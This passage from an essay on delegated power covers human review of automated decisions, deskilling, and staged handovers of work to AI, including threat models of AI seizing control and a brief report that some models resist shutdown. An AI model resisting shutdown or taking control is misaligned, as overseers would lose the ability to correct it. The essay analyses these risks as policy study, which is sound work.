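The study supported a product decision that Anthropic wanted to make. Its testers were not risking their own files, and people may be more careful with work they care about. But the command was clearly dangerous, so the test was easier than many real ones. Users' settings also suggest that they find the requests tiresome. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

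In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated checker the default for most individual and team subscribers. The checker sends the decision back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can return to manual approval at any time, so they keep the formal right to review every command. In practice, one automated system now supervises another, and the user sees mainly the cases in which the two systems disagree.

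### What an override rate shows

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad, so an approval rate that high does not by itself show rubber-stamping. As an illustration, four invented reviewers each check 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 40 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Recommendations overruled | Mistakes corrected | Good recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
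|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Finds every mistake | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrules 40 at random | 40 | about 2 | about 38 | about 77 |
| Overrules freely | 100 | 30 | 70 | 80 |

Two of these reviewers each override 4% of decisions, but one removes every mistake and the other nearly doubles the number of mistakes. The reviewer who overrides most often corrects 30 of the original mistakes but still leaves the largest number of wrong decisions.

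How often a reviewer is right when disagreeing with the software is more informative than how often they disagree. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overruling the software helps only when the reviewer is right in more than half of those cases. An organisation can estimate that accuracy by giving a sample of disputed cases to other experts who don't know which answer came from the software. Waiting for outcomes works less well because some can't be observed. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan.

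This measure does not capture the mistakes a reviewer accepted. Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers miss, and they also keep reviewers attentive. The planted errors have to resemble real mistakes, because someone who spots an absurd test case may still miss an outdated address.

A very short review time can show that no independent judgement took place. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out claims in which the test or treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. Even if every refusal was correct, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long review time is weaker evidence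 that someone did exercise judgement, since a person can look at a screen for ten minutes without questioning what it shows.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. The software scored 24 answers, some already on file and the rest chosen by a clerk during an interview. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, more than 22 points put someone in the second profile and more than 59 in the third. People in the third profile could get almost none of the usual training or subsidised work. This restriction may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

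Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the designers meant the software only to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. Clerks changed fewer than 4% of the profiles it recommended. They had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it, and they could change one only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016). They also didn't know how the scoring worked. One would expect few overrides under these rules, whatever the clerks thought of the results.

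GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the profiling tool useless in their everyday work. Many clerks treated the computer's result as final, while others considered it as part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit the jobseeker. Some could also influence the profile before the software produced it, because clerks entered the interview answers. An override rate does not count this earlier influence, so it can understate human influence as well as overstate it.

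*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that clerks' ability to supervise it depends on policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. It criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking. The study's explanation is more hopeful, because a government can change its rules about justifying overrides more easily than it can change how people think.

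Clerks could overrule individual profiles, but they could not correct the scoring system or withdraw the power delegated to it. The ministry had designed it to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, but Niklas gives the actual shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. A clerk who saw one claimant at a time had no way to notice the difference. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against the system and persuaded the human rights commissioner to take it to the constitutional court. The court ruled against it in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year.

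### Ben Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government software. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He thinks such policies can make matters worse.

1. Software used in courts, policing and welfare makes mistakes, treats some groups unfairly and ignores circumstances that its designers did not anticipate.
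2. Governments answer these objections by promising that a person will oversee each decision.
3. People cannot reliably provide that oversight, because they accept wrong recommendations and overrule right ones.
4. The promise therefore leaves the faults in place, while persuading officials and the public that the software is safe to use.
5. When something goes wrong, the people who bought and designed the system can blame the person who signed.

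Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness and required each score to come with a list of them, but it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

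As an example of shifting blame, he describes the arrest of an innocent Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but the police leadership chose to give them such a tool.

The claim that people cannot oversee software is the weakest part of the argument, because the evidence varies with the setting. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate with the help of a program that predicts whether a child will be taken into care. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault made the program display some incorrect scores. They found in a 2020 paper that staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, even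 where overruling them required a supervisor's approval, so human review improved on the program's advice in these cases.

The Allegheny staff had heard the caller's account and could consult other records about the family, so they did not depend on the score for information. The errors in the scores were also real, rather than planted by an experimenter. But a technical fault may produce scores that plainly conflict with a family's history. The study gives less reason to expect staff to notice a subtle bias across all the scores. Green, who cites the study, also cites research in which wrong advice made experts' judgements worse.

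A defender of these systems can also say that Green sets the wrong standard, because officials make mistakes without software too and may do better with a flawed program than alone. Green acknowledges evidence that software can predict more accurately and consistently than officials do. The argument is a fair defence of using the program, but it doesn't show that a reviewer will correct the program's faults. If the program is good enough without effective review, its buyers can say so and publish the evidence.

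It is harder to show that oversight rules make governments adopt software they would otherwise have refused. *Loomis* is good evidence that the promise of human discretion can reassure a court. In Poland, by contrast, calling the software advisory did not stop people from criticizing it. The constitutional court ruled against the software, though its reason was that the government had set out the rules for personal data in the wrong kind of legal instrument.

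Green proposes that an agency justify its use of the software in writing, rather than that governments simply remove the reviewers. The justification would include evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would be able to review and approve it before the software comes into use. This moves the main check from thousands of hurried decisions to one that people have time to examine. A body that approves the system could become as docile as some of the legislatures described earlier, so its members would need independence from the agency. The body would also have to reconsider the system later, since the software and the people it affects both change.

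Green accepts that better design may improve human review, and points to experiments in which people decide for themselves before seeing the software's suggestion. Deciding first takes longer, which defeats part of the purpose of automation. But it also provides a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand, so an employer can find out how often the software changes people's minds and whether the change is for the better.

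### Legal tests of meaningful review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person gives explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

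In their guidelines, European data protection authorities reject a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let an organisation escape the article by having an employee click a button. They require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and they expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the first requirement but notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes oversight meaningful.

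In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the person might get no useful explanation from either company, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

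The SCHUFA test depends on who has real authority, regardless of who signs the refusal. If a bank almost always refuses applicants with low scores, that is evidence that the score determines the outcome, but it is not conclusive, because a bank that investigated every applicant independently might reach the same decisions. The Polish software would be a difficult case because clerks seldom changed its recommendations, but some had already influenced them through the answers they entered.

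Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, credit and law enforcement, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

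Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The obligations apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to set out how companies can comply.

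*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that neither law sufficiently addresses the quality of oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override a system but sets no minimum for how many mistakes they must catch. A system's maker could provide a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the reviewers might still perform no better than Anthropic's testers.

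For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most mistakes. If each independently caught 13.6% of mistakes, together they would catch about 25%. They would catch fewer if the same misleading image fooled both of them.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

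The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, where a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month.

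A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though that is not the time spent on each, because many people work in parallel and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, described the time operators have to check the intelligence as "exceedingly small" and expected mistakes to follow. He added that when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects.

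On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. Media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by 26 November 2026, so these causes remain unconfirmed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

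The reported causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer might still have approved the strike after an hour with the same file, and a recent photograph would have helped more than extra time. If people ignored a warning, the necessary information existed but did not reach or persuade anyone who could stop the attack. Only excessive trust in the software would be automation bias. None of these failures requires AI. In 1988, without any such software, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

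Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of mistake. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, a military cannot know whether its software makes strikes more or less accurate. The checks come too late for people a strike has already killed, but they can give commanders grounds to stop using the system before the next strike.

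## Dependence on the delegate and staged handovers to AI

A commander with good reason to stop using a targeting system still needs another way to choose targets. Any principal can face this problem. A principal may know exactly what the delegate is doing wrong, and have the right and the votes to dismiss it, but keep the delegate because doing without it would be worse.

In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Elon Musk's companies. One of those companies, SpaceX, operated the only American spacecraft then making regular crewed flights to the International Space Station, since NASA had retired its shuttles in 2011. Federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience, but according to The Wall Street Journal, officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts concluded that NASA and the Defense Department needed most of them.

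### How a fallback disappears

NASA had given up equipment that takes years to replace. Other principals keep the equipment and the skill but no longer have enough staff. Suppose a benefits office used to employ 200 officials, who each decided 50 claims a week. It now handles the same 10,000 claims with software and 20 officials, who are as skilled as before. If the office switches the software off, they can decide only 1,000 claims a week. Even if it trains 20 more officials every four weeks, it needs 36 weeks to get back to 200, and by then 180,000 claims are waiting.

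Other people may also have organised their work around what the delegate does. Hungary's new government faced this problem with its predecessor's emergency decrees. Britain faced it on a larger scale when it left the European Union in 2020, after 47 years in which European institutions had made much of its law. Parliament regained the power to make new laws long before it could replace the old ones, so it kept thousands of EU laws in force to avoid leaving gaps. In 2022 the government proposed that most of them should expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved them. It dropped the plan in May 2023 and chose instead to revoke about 600 of the nearly 5,000 laws.

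A principal with a complete fallback may still hesitate to take back the delegated power if rivals keep using the delegate. An insurer that went back to assessing every claim by hand might do it well and still lose customers to faster competitors. Training and spare equipment do not remove this disadvantage, because it depends on what competitors do.

### What happened to endoscopists' skill

Lost skill is the hardest of these to observe, because people may not notice it until they have to work alone. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

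*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

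They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) on days without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

The rate was 25.3% on days when the software was running, no better than the same doctors had achieved before they had it. The software looks useful only in comparison with the 22.4% on other days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

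The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Much of the fall came from the five female endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

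Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
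|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that while researchers were measuring the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after the software is removed.

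However, the Norwegian trial cannot rule out a modest lasting loss. For the experienced group, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase came on average about two years after they joined the study, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a decline. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no fall in unaided detection. An editorial about that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal.

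The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. With the Norwegian results added, a temporary dip looks more likely than a permanent loss. A hospital that switched the software off could probably cope with either, although its doctors would miss some patients' growths. But all these endoscopists had learned to work without AI first. Even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so we can infer little from the results about doctors who train with the software from the start and have no earlier skill to recover.

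### Proposals to hand over in stages

AI companies are delegating more of their own work to AI. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures don't measure how long Anthropic's engineers would need to do the work without Claude.

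*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how an AI company might hand over nearly everything to AI systems, including building and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. At first the company would defer to them only on some tasks. For example, people might keep control of strategy until later systems were good enough at it. Full deference would follow, partly because human work would by then be too slow to compete.

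The plan aims to preserve "option value", the freedom to choose differently later, and to leave people in charge of long-term questions such as how to govern the Earth. The AI systems would therefore have to stay corrigible, or willing to accept correction from a particular group of people. But full deference, as Redwood Research defines it, means that people would be in trouble if the AI were seriously misaligned (pursuing aims of its own). Taking power back at that stage would depend on the AI's willingness to give it up. Researchers have found that some existing models resist being shut down.

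*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust when the AI could seize control if it tried, and decisions when they routinely approve whatever it recommends. The draft compares people in the second situation to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would study the vizier.

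The two handovers may happen months apart. In the group's fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the AI becomes able to take over around September 2027, while it is still obeying orders from executives and politicians. Obedience to ordinary orders during such a period would be weak evidence that the AI would obey an order to stop.

A company might defend a staged handover by promising to reverse any stage that goes badly. The argument against relying on that promise has three premises and a conclusion.

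1. Each stage makes the principal more dependent on AI.
2. The more dependent the principal is, the more it costs to go back.
3. Competition punishes whoever goes back first.
4. The right to take power back may therefore outlive the ability to do it.

### Whether each stage adds to dependence

The Norwegian trial gives reason to doubt the first premise, since the doctors used AI for months and then worked about as well without it. Some delegated work is also work that nobody did before. If an AI system checks millions of old records that nobody had time to read, switching it off returns the organisation to where it was. Dependence grows only if people stop practising, leave, or build something else on the results.

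However, stages that are each reversible may not be reversible together. A hospital might have ten departments that automate their record-keeping one at a time, each planning to borrow clerks from the other nine if its software fails. The plan works for the first department, and a test of any single department might still succeed after several have automated. Once all ten have automated and let their clerks go, there is nobody left to borrow, even if the managers who approved each stage were right about that stage.

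Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies in the conference paper *Position*. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI rather than a sudden takeover. People have some control over these systems through voting and consumer choice, and they also have influence because the systems need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Both kinds of influence may weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought.

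On this view, people's labour is part of their fallback against their own institutions. Workers can strike, and officials can refuse to carry out an order. Someone with a job who loses their savings can usually rebuild them, but a pensioner may not be able to. A population that lived entirely on income from AI would be closer to the pensioner's position.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, is sceptical of this argument in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that people would still own the capital even if they earned no wages, and could tax whatever AI systems earned. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either assume that AI is misaligned or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite the technical problem of alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from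 misaligned AI.

Ownership is a weaker safeguard than Davidson suggests, because it depends on a state willing to enforce it. A formal claim to income also doesn't guarantee control over it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Davidson may well be right that a few people would keep control, which would answer the claim that all of humanity loses power. But most citizens would still be unable to take back the power they had delegated.

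### Whether dependence makes going back harder

Competing suppliers could make it easier to dismiss an AI system. If several companies sell systems that do the same work, a principal can replace one with another, and AI coding agents might do much of the rebuilding. A reader's comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares this to employment. A company's staff could ruin it by acting together, but its owners do not usually think they have handed over control. The staff have little reason to try this and would have to coordinate. Several AI systems from different developers, each monitoring the others, might restrain one another in a similar way.

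Competition of this kind helps a principal whose supplier raises its prices or performs badly. It helps less if the systems share a flaw. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of becoming unusable. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If a shared defect also has a 5% chance of making every supplier unusable, perhaps because they all trained their models in similar ways, that chance rises to at least 5%. Switching suppliers also doesn't help a principal who wants people to make the decisions again.

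Davidson expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them if they were about to lose control. Advisers could also make the reversal easier by planning it and retraining staff. But a leader may come to depend on the adviser as well. Another comment on the AI Futures Project's draft concerns whether a president who makes every decision from an AI's briefings has in effect handed the decisions over. An adviser from a different developer would reduce this risk if the leader listened to it. In trying to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines people choosing AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and dismissing warnings from those who use more truthful ones.

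The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may act so fast that people lack the information to intervene before it has finished, as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. He concluded that anyone who uses a machine they cannot effectively interfere with must be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. A staged handover gives people time to think between stages, but the machine may still act too fast for them to intervene during a stage.

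Davidson argues the opposite, that because gradual disempowerment would develop slowly, people could watch it happen, understand it better than they do now and respond with the help of powerful AI. This is a good objection to treating every early stage as an emergency, but dependence may grow while people are learning. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this as a general dilemma. A technology's harmful effects are hard to foresee while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive.

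A principal may also want to take back power because its own values have changed. Forethought, a research organisation, worries that AI systems could lock in the moral beliefs of people living today. It argues that if people hand power over to AI, they should choose systems that reflect on moral questions and revise their conclusions. Such systems might correct an inherited mistake without anyone having to overrule them. But if people rejected the new conclusions, they would need the practical ability to overrule the AI even more than before.

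### Whether competition punishes going back

Under the third premise, what is best for each company conflicts with what is best for all of them. Suppose two rival companies use an AI system that both now think is dangerous. Going back to the old way costs a company 10. If only one goes back, it also loses business worth 25 to the other. Each company that goes back reduces the danger to both, a benefit worth 15 to each.

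| Choice | Result for company A | Result for company B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the system | 0 | 0 |
| Only A goes back | −20 | 40 |
| Only B goes back | 40 | −20 |
| Both go back | 20 | 20 |

Both companies would gain if both withdrew the system. But each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, so without an agreement neither withdraws it. Each has the right to stop and could afford the cost of 10, but the prospect of losing business to the other company deters it.

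Davidson thinks leaders could solve this problem because only a few companies and governments lead in AI. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a partner who cheats, and trustworthy AI could help them check compliance. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument answer that the parties would also have to agree how to divide the gains from cooperating, and that each has a reason to hold out for better terms. For example, a company that is ahead may want to freeze everyone's position, while one that is behind may want time to catch up.

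In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Keeping to the limits should be easier than withdrawing a system already in use, because they would apply before anyone depended on the more powerful systems. The companies would still need a measure they could all trust. OpenAI's leaders suggested one based on how well a model predicts text, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that developers could easily game it.

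Competitive pressure may also vary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If a war or a chip shortage interrupted progress, a company that paused would have less to fear from rivals. It would still depend on the systems it already had, but it might have time to rebuild a fallback.

### Choosing a stage that may be permanent

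The argument is strongest where people stop doing the work, several stages share one fallback, and rivals would keep going if one party stopped. Even then, it doesn't prove that handing over is a mistake. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, which might be more competent and less selfish than the people it replaced. Redwood Research would much prefer more time for safety work, but suggests that in a rush, full deference to AI only slightly above the minimum necessary ability may be the best strategy available. Its post gives the AI perhaps a greater than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers. That figure is a personal judgement and depends heavily on the start being good.

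The AI Futures Project expects those in charge to trust AI systems too early and hand decisions over to them too late. AI systems might already be able to seize control while people still insist on approving their work. The approvals would then slow down useful work but offer little protection against a takeover.

Stages are still useful if they give people a chance to stop. A company can watch how an AI system performs with limited power before giving it more, and declining the next stage is usually easier than undoing the last one. To benefit, the company has to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop. It also has to ask whether it would take the next step if that step were permanent. If it would not, it needs to estimate how much disruption and loss going back would cause, including if other companies did not go back too.

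## What keeps a reserve power credible

A delegate can also estimate how much the principal would lose by taking the power back, and so how much harm the principal would tolerate before acting. That tolerance depends on three quantities: F, the loss from working without the delegate; K, the money, time and political trouble that an attempt to revoke the power takes, whether or not it succeeds; and q, the chance that it succeeds.

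Suppose the delegate is doing harm worth H. A successful revocation saves the principal H but costs F, so the principal gains by trying only if

q(H − F) > K.

This rearranges to H > F + K/q, so the delegate can do harm up to F + K/q and keep its power. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a principal whose legal right to revoke stays the same throughout.

| Situation | F | K | q | Harm the principal tolerates |
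|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal could soon manage alone | 20 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| Some trained staff have left, and the delegate has allies | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 60 |
| The delegate is hard to replace and hard to remove | 60 | 10 | 0.25 | 100 |

The tolerated harm more than triples, although the law stays the same and an attempt never takes more resources. In the last row, halving K or doubling q would lower the tolerated harm from 100 to 80, and halving F would lower it to 70.

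The delegate acts on its beliefs about these figures, so if it overestimates the principal's dependence, it may go too far and lose its power. A principal with many delegates may also act at a loss to warn the others. If the warning were worth 5 whether or not the attempt worked, the last figure in the table would again fall to 80. But a failed attempt might encourage the others by showing them how weak the principal is.

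### Automatic expiry and guaranteed meetings

With automatic expiry, the power returns to the principal unless it is renewed, so the principal doesn't have to attempt a revocation. K/q therefore drops out, and the principal should refuse to renew whenever H is greater than F. This lowers the tolerated harm from 100 to 60 in the last row of the table, but only from 30 to 20 in the first. Expiry helps most when the principal has trouble acting, but it doesn't reduce dependence.

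Legislatures often renew expiring powers as a matter of routine. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The powers were due to end after six months, but Parliament kept renewing and re-enacting them until a permanent law replaced them in 2001. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it went on extending the other two.

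The expiry date of those two provisions did eventually matter, but Congress made little use of it until it had new information. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress let the provisions lapse briefly in June 2015, then restored them in a law that ended bulk collection. They expired in March 2020, when the two houses could not agree on another extension.

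Routine renewal can also mean that a delegation is working. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) describes how the Canadian government and its central bank, the Bank of Canada, have renewed their agreement on a 2% inflation target every five years since 1995. The bank's research has repeatedly found no compelling case for a different approach. That may well be right, but the government is relying partly on the bank to assess the power delegated to it.

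Expiry fails when the delegate controls the body that votes on renewal, as Hitler did when the Reichstag extended the Enabling Act. It also fails when the delegate has another power ready, as President Trump did when his section 122 tariffs ran out.

A principal made up of many people benefits from meetings that the delegate cannot prevent, because members who would not rebel alone can find out how many others agree with them. But such meetings only help if the members want to hold them. America's National Emergencies Act requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. Congress largely ignored this requirement for four decades, and the emergencies continued. If an emergency had lapsed whenever a house failed to meet, the president's allies would have had a reason to hold the meeting.

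### Keeping a fallback in working order

A fallback lowers F, but it is expensive and may not be ready in time. In 2014, to avoid depending on SpaceX, NASA hired both SpaceX, for up to $2.6 billion, and Boeing, for up to $4.2 billion, to carry astronauts. Boeing's first flight with a crew, in June 2024, had trouble with its thrusters. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and its two astronauts came home the following March with SpaceX. When Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts three months later, SpaceX's spacecraft was still the only one of the two that NASA could rely on.

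Airlines have to maintain their pilots' skill at flying by hand, even though pilots seldom need it. Automatic systems do the flying for most of a flight, but pilots must take over if those systems fail. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that constant use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed.

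Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying seemed to do better at these tasks.

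The sample was small, and the researchers did not assign pilots different amounts of practice, so the study can't show how much practice is enough. It does suggest that practising the physical task may miss the skills that people lose first. If a benefits office wants its staff to remain able to work without software, they should practise deciding which records to request as well as checking the arithmetic. Realistic practice can also be too dangerous to do on the job. Airline pilots can practise flying by hand in good weather with passengers on board, but they need a simulator to practise for an emergency.

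Drills show whether a fallback works before anyone needs it. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to repair whatever breaks. Such drills are good preparation for accidents, but they reveal less about a delegate who wants to keep power, because he can cooperate in a drill and resist the real order. A drill may also leave out the hardest step. A board that rehearses a shutdown beginning with a signed order does not learn whether its members could agree to sign one.

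### Information, small uses and partial revocation

A principal can respond only to the harm it knows about. If the principal in the last row of the table sees only half the harm, it will do nothing until the true figure reaches 200. Information from someone other than the delegate can correct this. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 partly to avoid relying on the president's figures. But such a source helps little if nobody has time to read its reports, or if the delegate controls its budget.

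Using a power regularly in small matters keeps the procedure familiar and may make the delegate take the power more seriously. Federal agencies began to plan around the Congressional Review Act after Congress had used it many times. But frequent overruling can discourage a delegate from making an effort, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Small uses may also be weak evidence that the holder would use the power in a large matter. For example, an editor who changes a few words in every article might still be unwilling to dismiss his best-known columnist.

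Partial revocation, in which the principal takes back only the work that has gone wrong, lowers F. Suppose the delegate in the last row does several jobs, and the principal could replace it in the harmful one for 15 instead of 60. The tolerated harm then falls from 100 to 55. This works if the jobs are separable. If the delegate needs the same staff, data or equipment for all of them, taking away one may stop the rest. The delegate may also threaten to give up the other jobs, forcing the principal to revoke everything or nothing.

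### Three ways to overrule a central bank

Many governments let a central bank set interest rates without their approval but keep a power to overrule it. A government might use this power to win an election, because low interest rates are popular with borrowers, even though they can cause inflation. But a central bank can make a disastrous mistake, and voters cannot remove the people who run it. The power therefore has to be usable in a crisis and unattractive to use at other times.

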